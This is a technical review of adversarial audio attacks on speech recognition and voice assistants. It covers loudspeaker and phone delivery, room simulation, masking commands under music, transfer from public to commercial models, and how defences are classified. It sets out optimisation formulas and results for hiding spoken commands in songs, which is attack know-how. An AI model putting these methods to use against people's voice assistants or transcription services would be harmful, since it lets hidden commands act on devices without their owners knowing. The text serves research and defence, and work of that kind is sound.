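An attacker who uploads a file to a transcription service controls every sample the system receives. To reach a smart speaker, the attacker usually has to play the file aloud, and the sound changes on the way. Abdullah and colleagues therefore record which of four routes each attack uses to deliver its audio: over-the-line (an uncompressed file), over-the-air (a loudspeaker), over-the-telephone, or a catch-all category that includes compressed files such as MP3s.

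### What each route does to a perturbation

An uncompressed file arrives intact. MP3 compression saves space by storing less detail where listeners would hardly notice the loss, which can erase a quiet perturbation. Compression also involves rounding, which has no useful gradient. To make their perturbations robust to MP3 compression, Carlini and Wagner calculated each step of the search as if compression left the audio unchanged. Individual steps were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out enough for the search to succeed.

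A phone call also compresses the audio, adds static, loses some packets and delays others unevenly. Traditional calls carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, so anything the attacker adds outside that range disappears. Of the attacks in the 2020 table, only the untargeted Kenansville attack worked over the telephone.

When a loudspeaker plays the audio, it and the microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and the room adds noise and echoes. Suppose an echo is half as strong as the direct sound and arrives half a millisecond later, having travelled 17 centimetres further. At 1,000 Hz, half a millisecond is half a cycle, so the echo cancels half of the direct sound. At 2,000 Hz, it is a full cycle, so the echo makes the sound 1.5 times as strong. The echo has therefore tripled the strength of the 2,000 Hz sound relative to the 1,000 Hz sound, and moving the device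 a few centimetres would change that ratio again. Speech usually remains recognisable after such changes, but a perturbation may depend on a precise balance between frequencies.

Distance makes this worse. In the open, sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. A song and the perturbation hidden in it fade by the same amount, but the background noise at the microphone doesn't fade. Because the perturbation is quieter than the song, the noise masks it first.

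Abdullah and colleagues list distance, equipment and acoustic environment as separate conditions, because an attack may still work when one changes but fail when another does. They estimate that an attacker in the far corner of an average US room would be about 6 metres from the device. Most published tests use much shorter distances.

### Preparing the audio for many rooms

An attacker can simulate a room with its impulse response, which is the direct sound and echoes a microphone there would record after a single sharp click. Convolving the attack audio with this response adds up a delayed and scaled copy of the audio for the direct sound and each echo, which gives roughly what the microphone would record. Convolution uses only multiplication and addition, so the attacker can compute gradients through it.

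The attacker rarely knows the exact room, and therefore searches for a perturbation that works on average across many. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, used this approach against DeepSpeech:

minimise over δ: average over h and w of ℓ(f(h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + w), y) + c · ‖δ‖

Here h is an impulse response, ∗ is convolution and w is random noise. The filter B keeps only the part of the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where playback caused less distortion. The researchers collected 615 impulse responses and estimated the average from a random sample of them. This method, expectation over transformation, comes from image research, where it produced altered pictures that still fooled a classifier after someone printed and photographed them.

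Yakura and Sakuma also tried leaving out parts of the simulation. The only incomplete combination that worked was the filter and the noise without impulse responses, but the perturbation then had to be louder than the music. Adding the impulse responses made the perturbation 13.5 dB quieter in a cello piece by Bach and 15.6 dB quieter in a pop song.

### Three attacks through a loudspeaker

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid spoken commands in songs. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit, with full knowledge of the model. They made the songs robust by adding random noise during the search, without simulating echoes. Preparing a song took about two hours. They played the songs in a large meeting room, recorded them on an iPhone 1.5 metres away, and passed the recordings to Kaldi.

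The success rate was 90% or 96% with the best of three loudspeakers, depending on the command, and between 60% and 82% with the other two. Yuan and colleagues define the success rate as the share of a command's words that Kaldi transcribes correctly. They state this definition for the file tests and give no other for the loudspeaker tests. One of the two commands had twelve words: "Okay Google" and then an instruction to call a nine-digit number. If Kaldi got one digit wrong every time, the success rate would be 92%, even though the system would never call the right number.

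The perturbation also had to be much louder to work over the air. For the same two commands, the signal-to-noise ratio was 14.8 and 15.8 dB in the file tests but only 1.3 and 1.7 dB in the loudspeaker tests. Relative to the song, the perturbation had more than twenty times as much power in the loudspeaker tests, though Yuan and colleagues call it "slightly bigger".

Yakura and Sakuma count only exact transcripts as successes. They hid three short phrases in the two pieces of music, played them from half a metre away, and also broadcast them over FM to a radio in the same room. They found a version of each that worked in all ten plays by each route. But they chose these versions from a long series of intermediate results, so 100% probably overestimates the true success rate. A version that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding in all twenty plays, so a search through many candidates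 could easily find one that did.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, attacked commercial assistants, including Google Home and Amazon Echo, without access to their models. They report success for 49 of 50 commands (98%). A command counted as a success if at least one recording triggered it twice in up to 30 plays. A recording that works one time in ten would pass this test about 82% of the time. In a separate comparison of eight commands at 5 to 15 centimetres, 46 of 80 plays succeeded (58%). The range also varied. A command to turn off the light worked on an Echo from 2 metres, while one to open a website worked on Microsoft's Cortana from only 50 centimetres.

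| | Yuan and colleagues | Yakura and Sakuma | Chen, Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Kaldi, white-box | DeepSpeech, white-box | Commercial assistants, black-box |
| Distance | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 5 to 200 cm |
| Reported success | 60–96% | 100% | 98% |
| What the percentage counts | Words transcribed correctly | Plays with the exact phrase | Commands with a recording that worked twice |
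| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.3–1.7 dB | 0.2–13.4 dB | 7.9–12.1 dB (averages by target) |

Two preparation times in the 2020 table by Abdullah and colleagues do not measure how long an attacker needs to prepare a recording. The 18 hours listed for Yakura and Sakuma are the time it took to test one phrase in one piece of music, by playing 500 intermediate versions ten times each. The 4.6 hours listed for Devil's Whisper are the length of the audio used to train a model.

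### Later results

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* includes an attack that can be prepared without any contact with the target. It worked 52% of the time on average against five commercial voice assistants, including Siri and Google Assistant. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites another attack that worked from up to 6 metres away, about the distance across the average US room, even without a line of sight. The audible prefixes designed by Liu and colleagues lost little of their effect when played through a loudspeaker, probably because they can be loud as long as they sound like something ordinary.

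Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, show how much the success of an attack played through a loudspeaker depends on the equipment and the model. While building a dataset for testing detectors, they attacked speaker verification models from 30 centimetres in a soundproof studio, with three loudspeakers and three phones. Audio prepared on the target model always worked when delivered as a file. After playback, it still worked virtually every time on ECAPA, a model that uses MFCCs, but only 33.5% of the time on RawNet, which learns its features from the raw waveform. The RawNet figure ranged from 21.6% to 48.3% across the nine loudspeaker-phone pairs, and the attack worked more often through the $90 loudspeaker than the $300 one.

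Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RawNet's learned features, which they consider less robust to playback than MFCCs. However, audio prepared on the other three models succeeded against RawNet 79.5% of the time after playback. The drop therefore seems to come from the perturbations prepared on RawNet. These may rely on fine details of the waveform that playback destroys.

They then trained a neural network to predict how each pair of devices would change a recording, and used it while preparing the audio. This doubled the success rate against RawNet to 66.9%. Part of the gain may simply come from a larger margin above the threshold. The ordinary attack stops as soon as the score reaches the threshold, leaving no margin for damage during playback, while the new one continues until the audio also passes after a simulated playback. The experiment does not separate the effect of this margin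 from the effect of modelling the devices.

### Inaudible, noise-like and clean

Abdullah and colleagues also classify attacks by what people hear. Inaudible attacks send commands in ways people cannot hear, such as by ultrasound or light. Noise-like attacks sound like noise to people but contain a command that the system recognises. Clean attacks sound like an ordinary recording, such as a song, but contain a hidden command.

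The classes describe the whole recording, not just the perturbation. A song with an inaudible perturbation counts as clean because people still hear the song.

The 2020 table classes CommanderSong as clean, but in an online survey by Yuan and colleagues, an average of 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the songs prepared for loudspeakers. Many thought the noise came from a loudspeaker or a radio, and only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself. (Yakura and Sakuma misreport the 2.2% as the share who noticed changed lyrics.) Nobody identified a word of the hidden commands. The songs are therefore clean only in the sense that people hear music and no command.

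Other papers are also ambiguous about whether an attack is hidden from listeners. Yakura and Sakuma describe their recordings as "almost unnoticeable", although between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal. In the Devil's Whisper study, 82.5% of responses described noise or talking in the music, but nobody recognised more than half of a command's words on first hearing. It would be clearer to report separately how many people noticed something odd and how many understood the command. Noticing something odd matters less if people blame it on a cheap loudspeaker.

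The clean class also has no sharp boundary. As Yuan and colleagues prepared songs to withstand more noise, the songs sounded less like the originals and more like the spoken command. When they started from silence instead of a song, the result sounded so much like the command that any user would notice it, so it belongs to none of the three classes.

### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

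A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies hard to hear, both while it lasts and for a short time afterwards. This is auditory masking. An attacker can use a model of human hearing to calculate, for each moment and frequency, how loud an added sound can be before people hear it. The search then adds a penalty for whatever exceeds that threshold:

Σ_k max(L_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0)

L_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and θ_x(k) is the threshold calculated from the original recording. Suppose a song has a loud note at 1,000 Hz, which raises the threshold to 50 dB at 1,100 Hz but leaves it at 10 dB at 4,000 Hz. A 40 dB perturbation then has no penalty at 1,100 Hz but a penalty of 30 dB at 4,000 Hz, so the search shifts the perturbation to frequencies that the note masks.

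Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) introduced this idea in an attack on Kaldi, using the thresholds to limit where the search could add sound. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used the penalty above against Lingvo, a neural speech recognition system from Google. They first found a perturbation that produced the chosen sentence, then reduced its audible part while keeping the transcript the same.

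Accounts differ on whether the attack by Qin and colleagues worked over the air. Chen, Yuan and colleagues say it succeeded in the real world. Abdullah and colleagues list it among the over-the-air attacks in their text, but their table records only delivery as a file. The table is right, because Qin and colleagues tested the more robust version of their attack in simulated rooms and did not play it through a loudspeaker.

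*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) reports loudspeaker attacks that worked in several environments while remaining virtually imperceptible. It combines a masking penalty with automatically generated impulse responses. Combining the two is difficult because the masking threshold comes from the original file, and a small loudspeaker may reproduce a bass note too weakly to hide the perturbation beneath it. MP3 compression is also likely to damage a masked perturbation, because it uses a similar model of hearing to discard detail that people are unlikely to notice.

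### Why the usual measures say little about hearing

Many papers measure a perturbation by its Euclidean norm, also called the L2 distance, which depends only on its total energy. In ten seconds of audio with 160,000 samples, a hiss that alternates between 25 and −25 throughout has the same norm as a 100-sample click that alternates between 1,000 and −1,000. A listener might not notice the hiss under music but would probably hear the click. The signal-to-noise ratio for the whole recording is also the same. Neither measure accounts for masking.

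Devil's Whisper hid the command "Okay Google, take a picture" in a song and, for comparison, mixed an ordinary synthetic voice saying the same words into that song. The signal-to-noise ratio was 6.45 dB for the attack and 7.15 dB for the mixture, so the added sound was slightly quieter in the mixture. Yet 60% of listeners could identify the command in the mixture, and none could in the attack, where the added sound did not sound like speech.

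Measures from the telephone industry aren't a ready replacement because, as Abdullah and colleagues point out, they measure damage such as lost packets and white noise, which existing attacks don't cause.

### Positive and negative decibels

The decibel values are also easy to misread, because a quiet perturbation has a negative value on Carlini and Wagner's scale but a positive signal-to-noise ratio. If a table lists Carlini and Wagner's −31 dB next to CommanderSong's 1.7 dB under the heading "signal-to-noise ratio", the quieter perturbation will look much louder.

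Reversing the sign is not enough, since one scale uses peaks and the other average power. The full conversion is

SNR = −dB_x(δ) − C_x + C_δ

C_x and C_δ are the ratios of peak to root-mean-square amplitude, in decibels, for the original and the perturbation. Suppose the peak of the speech is eight times its root-mean-square amplitude (18 dB) and the peak of the perturbation is three times its own (9.5 dB). Then −31 dB corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 31 − 18 + 9.5 = 22.5 dB. Converting the published average requires either the audio files or both of these ratios.

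The same decibel figure can have opposite meanings on different scales. When Yakura and Sakuma left out the impulse responses, the signal-to-noise ratio for the Bach piece was −4.2 dB, meaning the perturbation had 2.6 times the power of the music. On Carlini and Wagner's scale, −4.2 dB would mean that the perturbation's peak amplitude was 62% of the speech's.

Yakura and Sakuma seem to have reversed their comparison of signal-to-noise ratios. They write that the ratios were larger for the Bach recordings than for the pop song, but at a 100% success rate they were 9.3, 5.3 and 0.2 dB for Bach and 11.8, 13.4 and 2.6 dB for the pop song. Their explanation, that the singing helped to form the hidden phrases and so the pop song needed less perturbation, fits these figures.

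### What a listening test needs

Listening tests measure perception directly, but only if participants listen to the recordings. Yuan and colleagues asked each of their 204 participants to listen to 26 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Playing every recording once would take nearly nine minutes, yet the researchers report that the whole survey took five to six. Many participants must have skipped part of the audio, which weakens the finding that nobody recognised a command.

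The survey used only altered songs, so we can't tell how many people would have called the originals noisy. For comparison, Chen, Yuan and colleagues also tested songs with an ordinary synthetic voice mixed in, at a volume that triggered the devices about as often as their attack did. On first hearing, an average of 43% of listeners recognised more than half of the command's words in these mixtures, while none did in the attack songs. After a second hearing, the figures were 65% for the mixtures and 1.4% for the attack, so the participants could recognise a hidden command when it was audible. But the researchers had already dropped five of their ten songs because the commands were easier to notice in them, so the results apply to well-chosen songs.

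What listeners already know also affects what they hear. According to the demonstration page for *Devil's Whisper*, the hidden commands become easier to understand once someone has revealed them. A fair test should therefore first ask people what they noticed, and only then mention a command. Yakura and Sakuma, for example, first asked whether anything sounded abnormal, then said that the recording contained a voice and asked for its words, and finally offered eight phrases to choose from.

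Even with the list, most people said they couldn't tell. Across the six recordings, 46 answers named a phrase, and 6 of those (13%) were correct. Guessing would give almost the same rate, one in eight, so there is no sign that the listeners understood anything. With only 25 people per recording, though, the test could have missed a small share who did.

Abdullah and colleagues add that age, first language, hearing, equipment and background noise all affect what people understand, and that existing studies don't cover the full range of these factors. Listening tests should also match the playback conditions of the claimed attack. A listener wearing headphones may hear faint noise that would be inaudible in a living room, while a cheap loudspeaker may expose a perturbation that the music would otherwise mask.

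## Whether an attack on one model works on another

Transferability is the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to work on another. Nobody outside Amazon can compute gradients through Alexa, but an attacker can download a public model and search for a perturbation that fools it. The attacker can then play the resulting audio to Alexa and see whether it works there too. In this attack, the public model is the surrogate and Alexa is the target. White-box attacks on public models threaten closed systems mainly to the extent that they transfer.

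Transfer can be targeted or untargeted. If the surrogate transcribes an altered song as "open the door" and the target transcribes it as "oh when the tour", the transfer is untargeted. Abdullah and colleagues define transfer as the second model also getting the input wrong, which covers both kinds. In their experiment, however, they counted only targeted transfer, in which the second model transcribes the attacker's exact phrase.

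### Nine copies of one model

One study trained nine DeepSpeech models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. It then took 98 recordings that all nine models transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's search to alter them so that a surrogate model transcribed each as one of 11 chosen phrases, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". This produced 17,243 adversarial examples, some quiet and some louder, and the surrogate was more confident about the louder ones. None transferred to the other models, and the attacker's phrase did not appear even among their ten most likely transcripts.

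Giving the models the same random seed as well made no difference. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics cards, which introduce small random differences during training, so two runs with identical settings still produce different models.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of examples suggests, because there were only 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase, and many examples are different versions of the same combination. Still, no combination succeeded, which is a clear result for this kind of model.

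To test whether transfer was possible at all, the researchers made it as easy as they could by replacing the malicious command with the model's second most likely transcript. For "Mary had a little lamb", that might be "Mary belittled a lamb". The quiet examples transferred 6.5% of the time and the louder ones 40%. With the third most likely transcript, the rates fell to 3% and 31%.

Abdullah and colleagues stress how low 6.5% is when the two transcripts are almost the same. The gap between 6.5% and 40% seems at least as informative, because it suggests that an example with a wide margin on the surrogate is much more likely to work on another model. Some of the 40% may have little to do with the attack, though. Models trained on the same data probably have similar second choices, and ordinary noise of the same strength, which the experiment did not include as a control, might sometimes produce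 them too.

The researchers also tried projected gradient descent, which repeatedly strengthens the phrase while keeping the change to each sample within a fixed limit. None of these examples transferred either, though it is unclear how many there were. The printed total is 239,968, but this omits the 64,293 examples for "open the door", which would bring it to 304,261. The text gives 250,000. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding, because none of the examples transferred.

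Abdullah and colleagues concluded that attacks are hard to transfer between models because of an inherent property of speech recognition. They advised researchers to focus on defences against attacks that already work on black-box systems, since white-box attacks posed little threat to real systems.

### Adding noise to the search

Chen and colleagues suspected instead that the perturbations had fitted one model too closely. They used the same gradient method on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, but added a noise model to the search so that the phrase had to survive disturbance. They tried to hide ten phrases in two-second clips of songs, and five of the phrases transferred:

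| Phrase | Examples that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also worked on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also worked on Microsoft's service | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 | 4.89–12.15 dB |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 | 5.11–6.16 dB |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 | 5.27–8.5 dB |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 | 3.85–7.3 dB |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 | 4.86–9.27 dB |

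For "turn off the light", 87 of 92 examples worked on Microsoft's service, but all 92 failed on the next version of DeepSpeech. Similarity between two models is evidently a poor guide to whether an example will transfer.

An example counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in Microsoft's five most likely transcripts or DeepSpeech's ten, even with an extra "hey" at the start, whereas a voice assistant would normally act only on the top transcript. The 92 examples are also snapshots from one search on one clip, so the 87 successes are closer to a single success than to separate ones. Of the other five phrases, other systems recognised only fragments, such as "bluetooth" from "connect bluetooth".

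The perturbations were loud as well. Those for "turn off the light" had between about an eighth and a third of the song's power.

Chen and colleagues also found that timing may matter. A CTC model can accept a word at very different speeds, and on four-second clips the search stretched "weather" to about twice its normal length. Other systems may not recognise a word stretched that far. On two-second clips, the timing was closer to that of a synthetic voice, and the attacks transferred better. Attacks may therefore transfer partly because they contain a disguised pronunciation of the command. This would fit Yuan and colleagues' observation that songs prepared to withstand more noise sounded more like the command.

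### Do the two results conflict?

The two groups' measurements are compatible because their experiments differed. Abdullah and colleagues altered speech, added no noise to the search, and counted only the exact phrase as a success. Chen and colleagues used music and louder perturbations, and counted successes more leniently. The groups disagree about why attacks fail to transfer, and Chen and colleagues have the better case. If the failure were inherent to speech recognition, changing the search should not have overcome it.

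A later experiment supports both sets of measurements. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, tried to hide "turn off the light" in 20 recordings and tested them on services from Baidu, iFlytek and Alibaba. Without noise in the search for a perturbation, the perturbation was almost inaudible, but only one or two recordings worked on each service. With a very high level of noise, 11 or 12 worked, but the noise completely covered the original audio. Success did not rise steadily with noise, since an intermediate level produced no successes.

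Guo and colleagues got similar rates, 11 to 13 out of 20, with dropout, which switches off random parts of the surrogate at each step so that the perturbation can't depend on any one of them. These rates may be inflated, because the researchers submitted a version to the services every ten steps and counted a recording as a success if any version worked.

By 2024, transfer to commercial systems no longer seemed unusual. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* reports a 100% success rate on both online transcription services and voice assistants for an attack that doesn't query them while preparing the audio. It reports about 30% for TransAudio, an earlier transfer attack that works on systems built like its surrogate. The claim that optimization attacks on speech almost never transfer is therefore out of date, although the original experiment still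 shows that audio optimized on one DeepSpeech model doesn't transfer by default.

### Why self-supervised models share weaknesses

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022), co-written by the lead author of the 2020 survey, found that targeted attacks could transfer with much quieter perturbations. The researchers attacked self-supervised models such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which first learn from large amounts of untranscribed audio, typically by predicting hidden parts of a recording. Developers then fine-tune these models on transcribed speech.

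The researchers took 85 audiobook recordings and chose a different sentence of similar length as the target for each. Their search lowered the combined loss of two surrogates, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, with dropout switched on. Out of 10,000 steps, they kept the version that did best on a third model. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 30 dB, so the perturbation had about a thousandth of the speech's power. They then tested the recordings on twelve other models:

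| Models | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Six self-supervised models, pretrained on audiobooks like the surrogates | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two self-supervised models, pretrained on other or additional speech | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four models without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

Targeted success here is one minus the word error rate, measured against the attacker's target sentence. If the target is "open the front door" and the model outputs "open the back door", the score is 75%, even though the attack did not produce the chosen command. A score of 81% therefore doesn't mean that 81% of the transcripts matched their targets exactly.

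The last row shows why the two kinds of transfer need separate figures. These four models almost never output the attacker's words, but they still got most of the real words wrong. Three of the four have an ordinary word error rate below 4%, so the attack must have caused nearly all of those three models' errors.

Olivier and colleagues then varied the pretraining while keeping the type of model the same. They compared Wav2Vec2 models pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio, on 960 hours, or not at all, and used each both as surrogate and as target. For this they measured success in characters:

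| Surrogate | Target | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained separately | 25–47% |
| Pretrained | Not pretrained | 7–11% |
| Not pretrained | Pretrained | 2–4% |
| Not pretrained | Not pretrained | 19–23% |

The surrogates in the first two rows were fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech. Because unrelated sentences share many characters, Olivier and colleagues treat any result up to about 20% as chance. By that standard, only the first row shows clear transfer.

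The models without pretraining were also less accurate, which could have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers included pretrained models fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of transcribed speech, which made about as many errors as the models without pretraining, or more. These models were still vulnerable as targets, so poor accuracy doesn't protect a model. But attacks built using them as surrogates transferred poorly to the larger models. In this experiment, transfer required both the surrogate and the target to be pretrained, but pretraining alone was not enough.

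Dropout also affected transfer. In one plotted example, switching it off made the search on the surrogate faster, but the attack then had no effect on the other models.

They argue that attacks transfer less often when the attacker demands a more specific output. With a vocabulary of 170,000 words, there are about 10²⁶ possible five-word sequences, while an attack on a small image classifier may have only ten labels to choose from. In a test on five speech models without this kind of pretraining, an attack that only had to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript transferred 18% of the time on average. Conversely, when the researchers required an image attack to produce several top labels in a fixed order, transfer fell from over 30% to about 10%, roughly the level of chance, although the attack still worked more than 95% of the time on the surrogate.

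An attack with a demanding target probably has to exploit many of the features a model has learned, and it transfers only if the other model has learned the same ones. Speech is redundant, so two models trained only to transcribe can rely on different features and both do well. A model that must predict missing audio needs to learn nearly all of them, so two such models have less room to differ. Olivier and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and did not directly measure how much the models' features overlap.

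### Four papers from 2026

Four recent papers test transfer on newer systems. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attack live speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* changes a recording's internal features and generates new audio from them. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attack private models fine-tuned from public ones. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) attack the component that converts speech into input for a language model.

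All four attacks are untargeted, so none of them shows that an attacker can make a closed system write a chosen sentence. They also differ in how much they change the audio:

| Source | Surrogate | Target | Signal-to-noise ratio | Word error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | 20 dB | 5–19% (2% without attack) |
| Xie and colleagues | Wav2Vec2 or HuBERT | Whisper-small | 20 dB | 4–5% (4% without attack) |
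| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Whisper-small | HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 | No limit | 40% and 42% |
| Nafez and colleagues | Public model | Its fine-tuned versions | At least 27 dB | 93% (16% without attack) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several, including Whisper and HuBERT | Three commercial services | 16 dB | 20–50% (2–4% without attack) |

The last row is for one English speaker, and its perturbations had about twelve times as much power, relative to the speech, as the loudest that Nafez and colleagues allowed. The first two rows understate the damage to the attacked portion, because the attack covers only three seconds of each recording while the error rate is measured over the whole recording.

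### The boundary around Whisper

The attack by Xie and colleagues uses a language model to guess the next words from the first few seconds of speech, then generates a perturbation to play over them. Perturbations made on Wav2Vec2 also harmed HuBERT, but Whisper-small's error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of normal. A version made on HuBERT, a version given the upcoming words in advance, and a universal perturbation did no better against Whisper-small.

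Xie and colleagues attribute this mainly to Whisper's design. Its decoder can use context to fill in a damaged passage, its 30-second window includes clean speech on both sides of the attack, and its mel features differ from the features Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT learn.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because none of the four methods optimized the perturbation for each recording or used a surrogate with a decoder like Whisper's. The attack by Olivier and colleagues did optimize the perturbation for each recording, over its whole length. With a quieter perturbation, at 30 dB, it made Speech2Text, which also has a decoder and had no self-supervised pretraining, get 63% of words wrong. A decoder therefore doesn't always stop untargeted transfer from CTC models.

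*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports transfer in the opposite direction, from Whisper-small to HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. The attacker passes a recording x through WavLM, a self-supervised model, and adds a perturbation δ to the features E(x) that it produces. A vocoder V, a network that turns features into sound, then generates the altered recording:

x_adv = V(E(x) + δ)

The search chooses δ so that Whisper-small is less likely to produce the correct transcript. Ordinary waveform attacks made on the same surrogate mostly transferred poorly to HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, which agrees with the boundary that Xie and colleagues found. The feature attack may transfer to these two models partly because WavLM is built much like them. If self-supervised models share features, as Olivier and colleagues suggest, perturbing WavLM's features should also affect HuBERT's.

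The attack also raised Whisper-large's error rate to 53%. On versions of Whisper-small trained to resist adversarial audio, it still caused error rates of 67% to 71%, while the error rate from the best waveform attack fell from 79% to between 30% and 39%.

The vocoder regenerates the whole waveform, so the paper measures quality with automatic scores and listeners instead of a signal-to-noise ratio. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals, and the volunteers' transcripts had an error rate of only 5.5%. Without the part of the search that attacks Whisper, the generated audio gave an error rate of 6.6%, so the vocoder itself caused few of the errors.

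### From a public model to its private versions

In the earlier example of a hospital with a private version of Whisper, the attacker had only the public model. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that attacks could transfer from a public model to a private version of it, and Nafez and colleagues confirmed this for untargeted attacks. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations made on the public models, without querying the private ones, raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The effect persisted after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. An attacker could probably make the hospital's transcripts useless this way, but the experiment doesn't show that they could insert a chosen drug name.

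The usual defence is to train the private model on adversarial examples made against its own current state. This reduced the error rate under attack to 42.8%. Nafez and colleagues argue that it spends effort on perturbations the attacker has no way of finding. Their method, TransferBreaker, instead makes about half of its training perturbations on the public model, which is the one the attacker has. For the rest, the search starts with the public model's gradient and gradually shifts towards the private model's. Training then minimises

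ℓ(f(x), y) + λ₁ · ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + λ₂ · ‖h(x + δ) − h_pub(x)‖² / d

Here f is the private model, x is a recording with the correct transcript y, and δ is the perturbation. The first two terms reward correct transcripts with and without the attack. In the third term, h(x + δ) is the private model's internal representation of the attacked recording, h_pub(x) is the public model's representation of the clean one, and d is the number of values in each representation. This term keeps the perturbation from moving the representation far from that of clean speech. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

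TransferBreaker lowered the error rate under attack to 27.8%. It raised the error rate on ordinary speech from 16.4% to 18.9%, still below the usual defence's 20.3%.

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can apply the same training to a public model with their own data and use the result as a surrogate. In tests on three kinds of model in Polish and Portuguese, this raised the average error rate to about 43%, compared with 24% for attacks made on the unmodified public model. Systems trained only on perturbations from the public model were more vulnerable to the adaptive attack, with error rates between 49% and 63%. The mixed perturbations therefore help, but much of the protection depends on the attacker using the public model without retraining it.

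### Commercial services in 2026

Many newer systems pass speech to a large language model through a speech tokenizer, which turns the sound into representations the language model can use. Zhang and colleagues attack this stage without aiming for any particular text. Their search makes the representations of the altered recording as different as possible from those of the original:

minimise over δ: Σ_k cos(f_k(x), f_k(x + δ))

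Each f_k is one of four surrogates: a speech tokenizer, HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and MFCC features. Two other terms keep the perturbation quiet and hide it under louder sounds.

Transfer to commercial services varied widely with the service and the language:

| Service | One English speaker | Several English speakers | Several Chinese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | 49.6% | 71.7% | 19.2% |
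| Doubao | 20.0% | 29.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 46.1% | 49.5% | 60.1% |

These are word error rates under attack. Without an attack, all of them were below 4%. For the single English speaker, random noise with slightly more power than the attack raised them only to between 3.7% and 6.7%, so the attack did much more than cover up the speech.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to directions in which a small change to the audio disturbs several models at once. They extracted one such shared direction from the surrogates' gradients for 30 recordings. Changing the audio only along this direction gave HuBERT a word error rate of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack with the shared direction removed. Because HuBERT was one of the surrogates, this explains how one perturbation can disturb several known models but is only indirect evidence about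 iFlytek or Doubao.

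## How defences are classified, and defences that change the audio or the model

TransferBreaker protected private models much less well once the attacker copied its training method. A defence's error rate depends on assumptions about the attacker, just as an attack's success rate does. Abdullah and colleagues describe defences along eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What they expect of a strong defence |
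|---|---|
| Attacker | It works even if the attacker knows the defence and its settings |
| Cost to the attacker | The attacker needs many more queries or much more audible distortion |
| Machine learning | It uses no trained model |
| Hardware | It needs only the existing microphone |
| Distance | It works across a room, or about 6 metres |
| Attack type | It stops optimization, signal-processing and other attacks |
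| Sound | It stops clean, noise-like and inaudible audio |
| Route | It works for files, loudspeakers and telephone calls |

The scheme was applied to five published defences, all of which try to detect attacks. Nobody had measured how much extra work any of the five created for an attacker. None covered phone calls, and only one had a positive result against an attacker who knew about the defence. In 2020 the scheme was mostly useful for showing which measurements were missing.

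Lan and colleagues consider the delivery route less of a problem. They argue that a defence that stops attacks delivered as files will also stop attacks through loudspeakers and telephones, because a file reaches the system undamaged. But an attacker who prepares audio for a loudspeaker makes the perturbation louder and more robust to noise, which should also help it survive any defence that disturbs the audio.

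### Placement and function

Chen and colleagues, who cover only speech recognition, classify defences by where they act. They list ten works on defences that act before the microphone, fifteen on defences between the microphone and the recogniser, and five on defences inside the recogniser. Defences in the first group check whether a person or a loudspeaker produced the sound. They label this group "universal", but an attacker can avoid the check by uploading an audio file, which doesn't pass through the microphone.

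Lan and colleagues classify defences by function. A proactive defence retrains the model, while a passive defence adds a component without changing the model. This component either detects and rejects attacks or purifies the audio by removing the perturbation.

The two schemes mostly group defences the same way, since retraining happens inside the recogniser and purification in front of it. An exception is a detector that checks for inconsistent activity within a neural network. It is inside the recogniser but doesn't make the recogniser harder to fool. Placement also affects which defences a customer can use. A bank that buys speaker verification as an online service can purify recordings before sending them, but it can't retrain the model.

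### Attackers who know the defence

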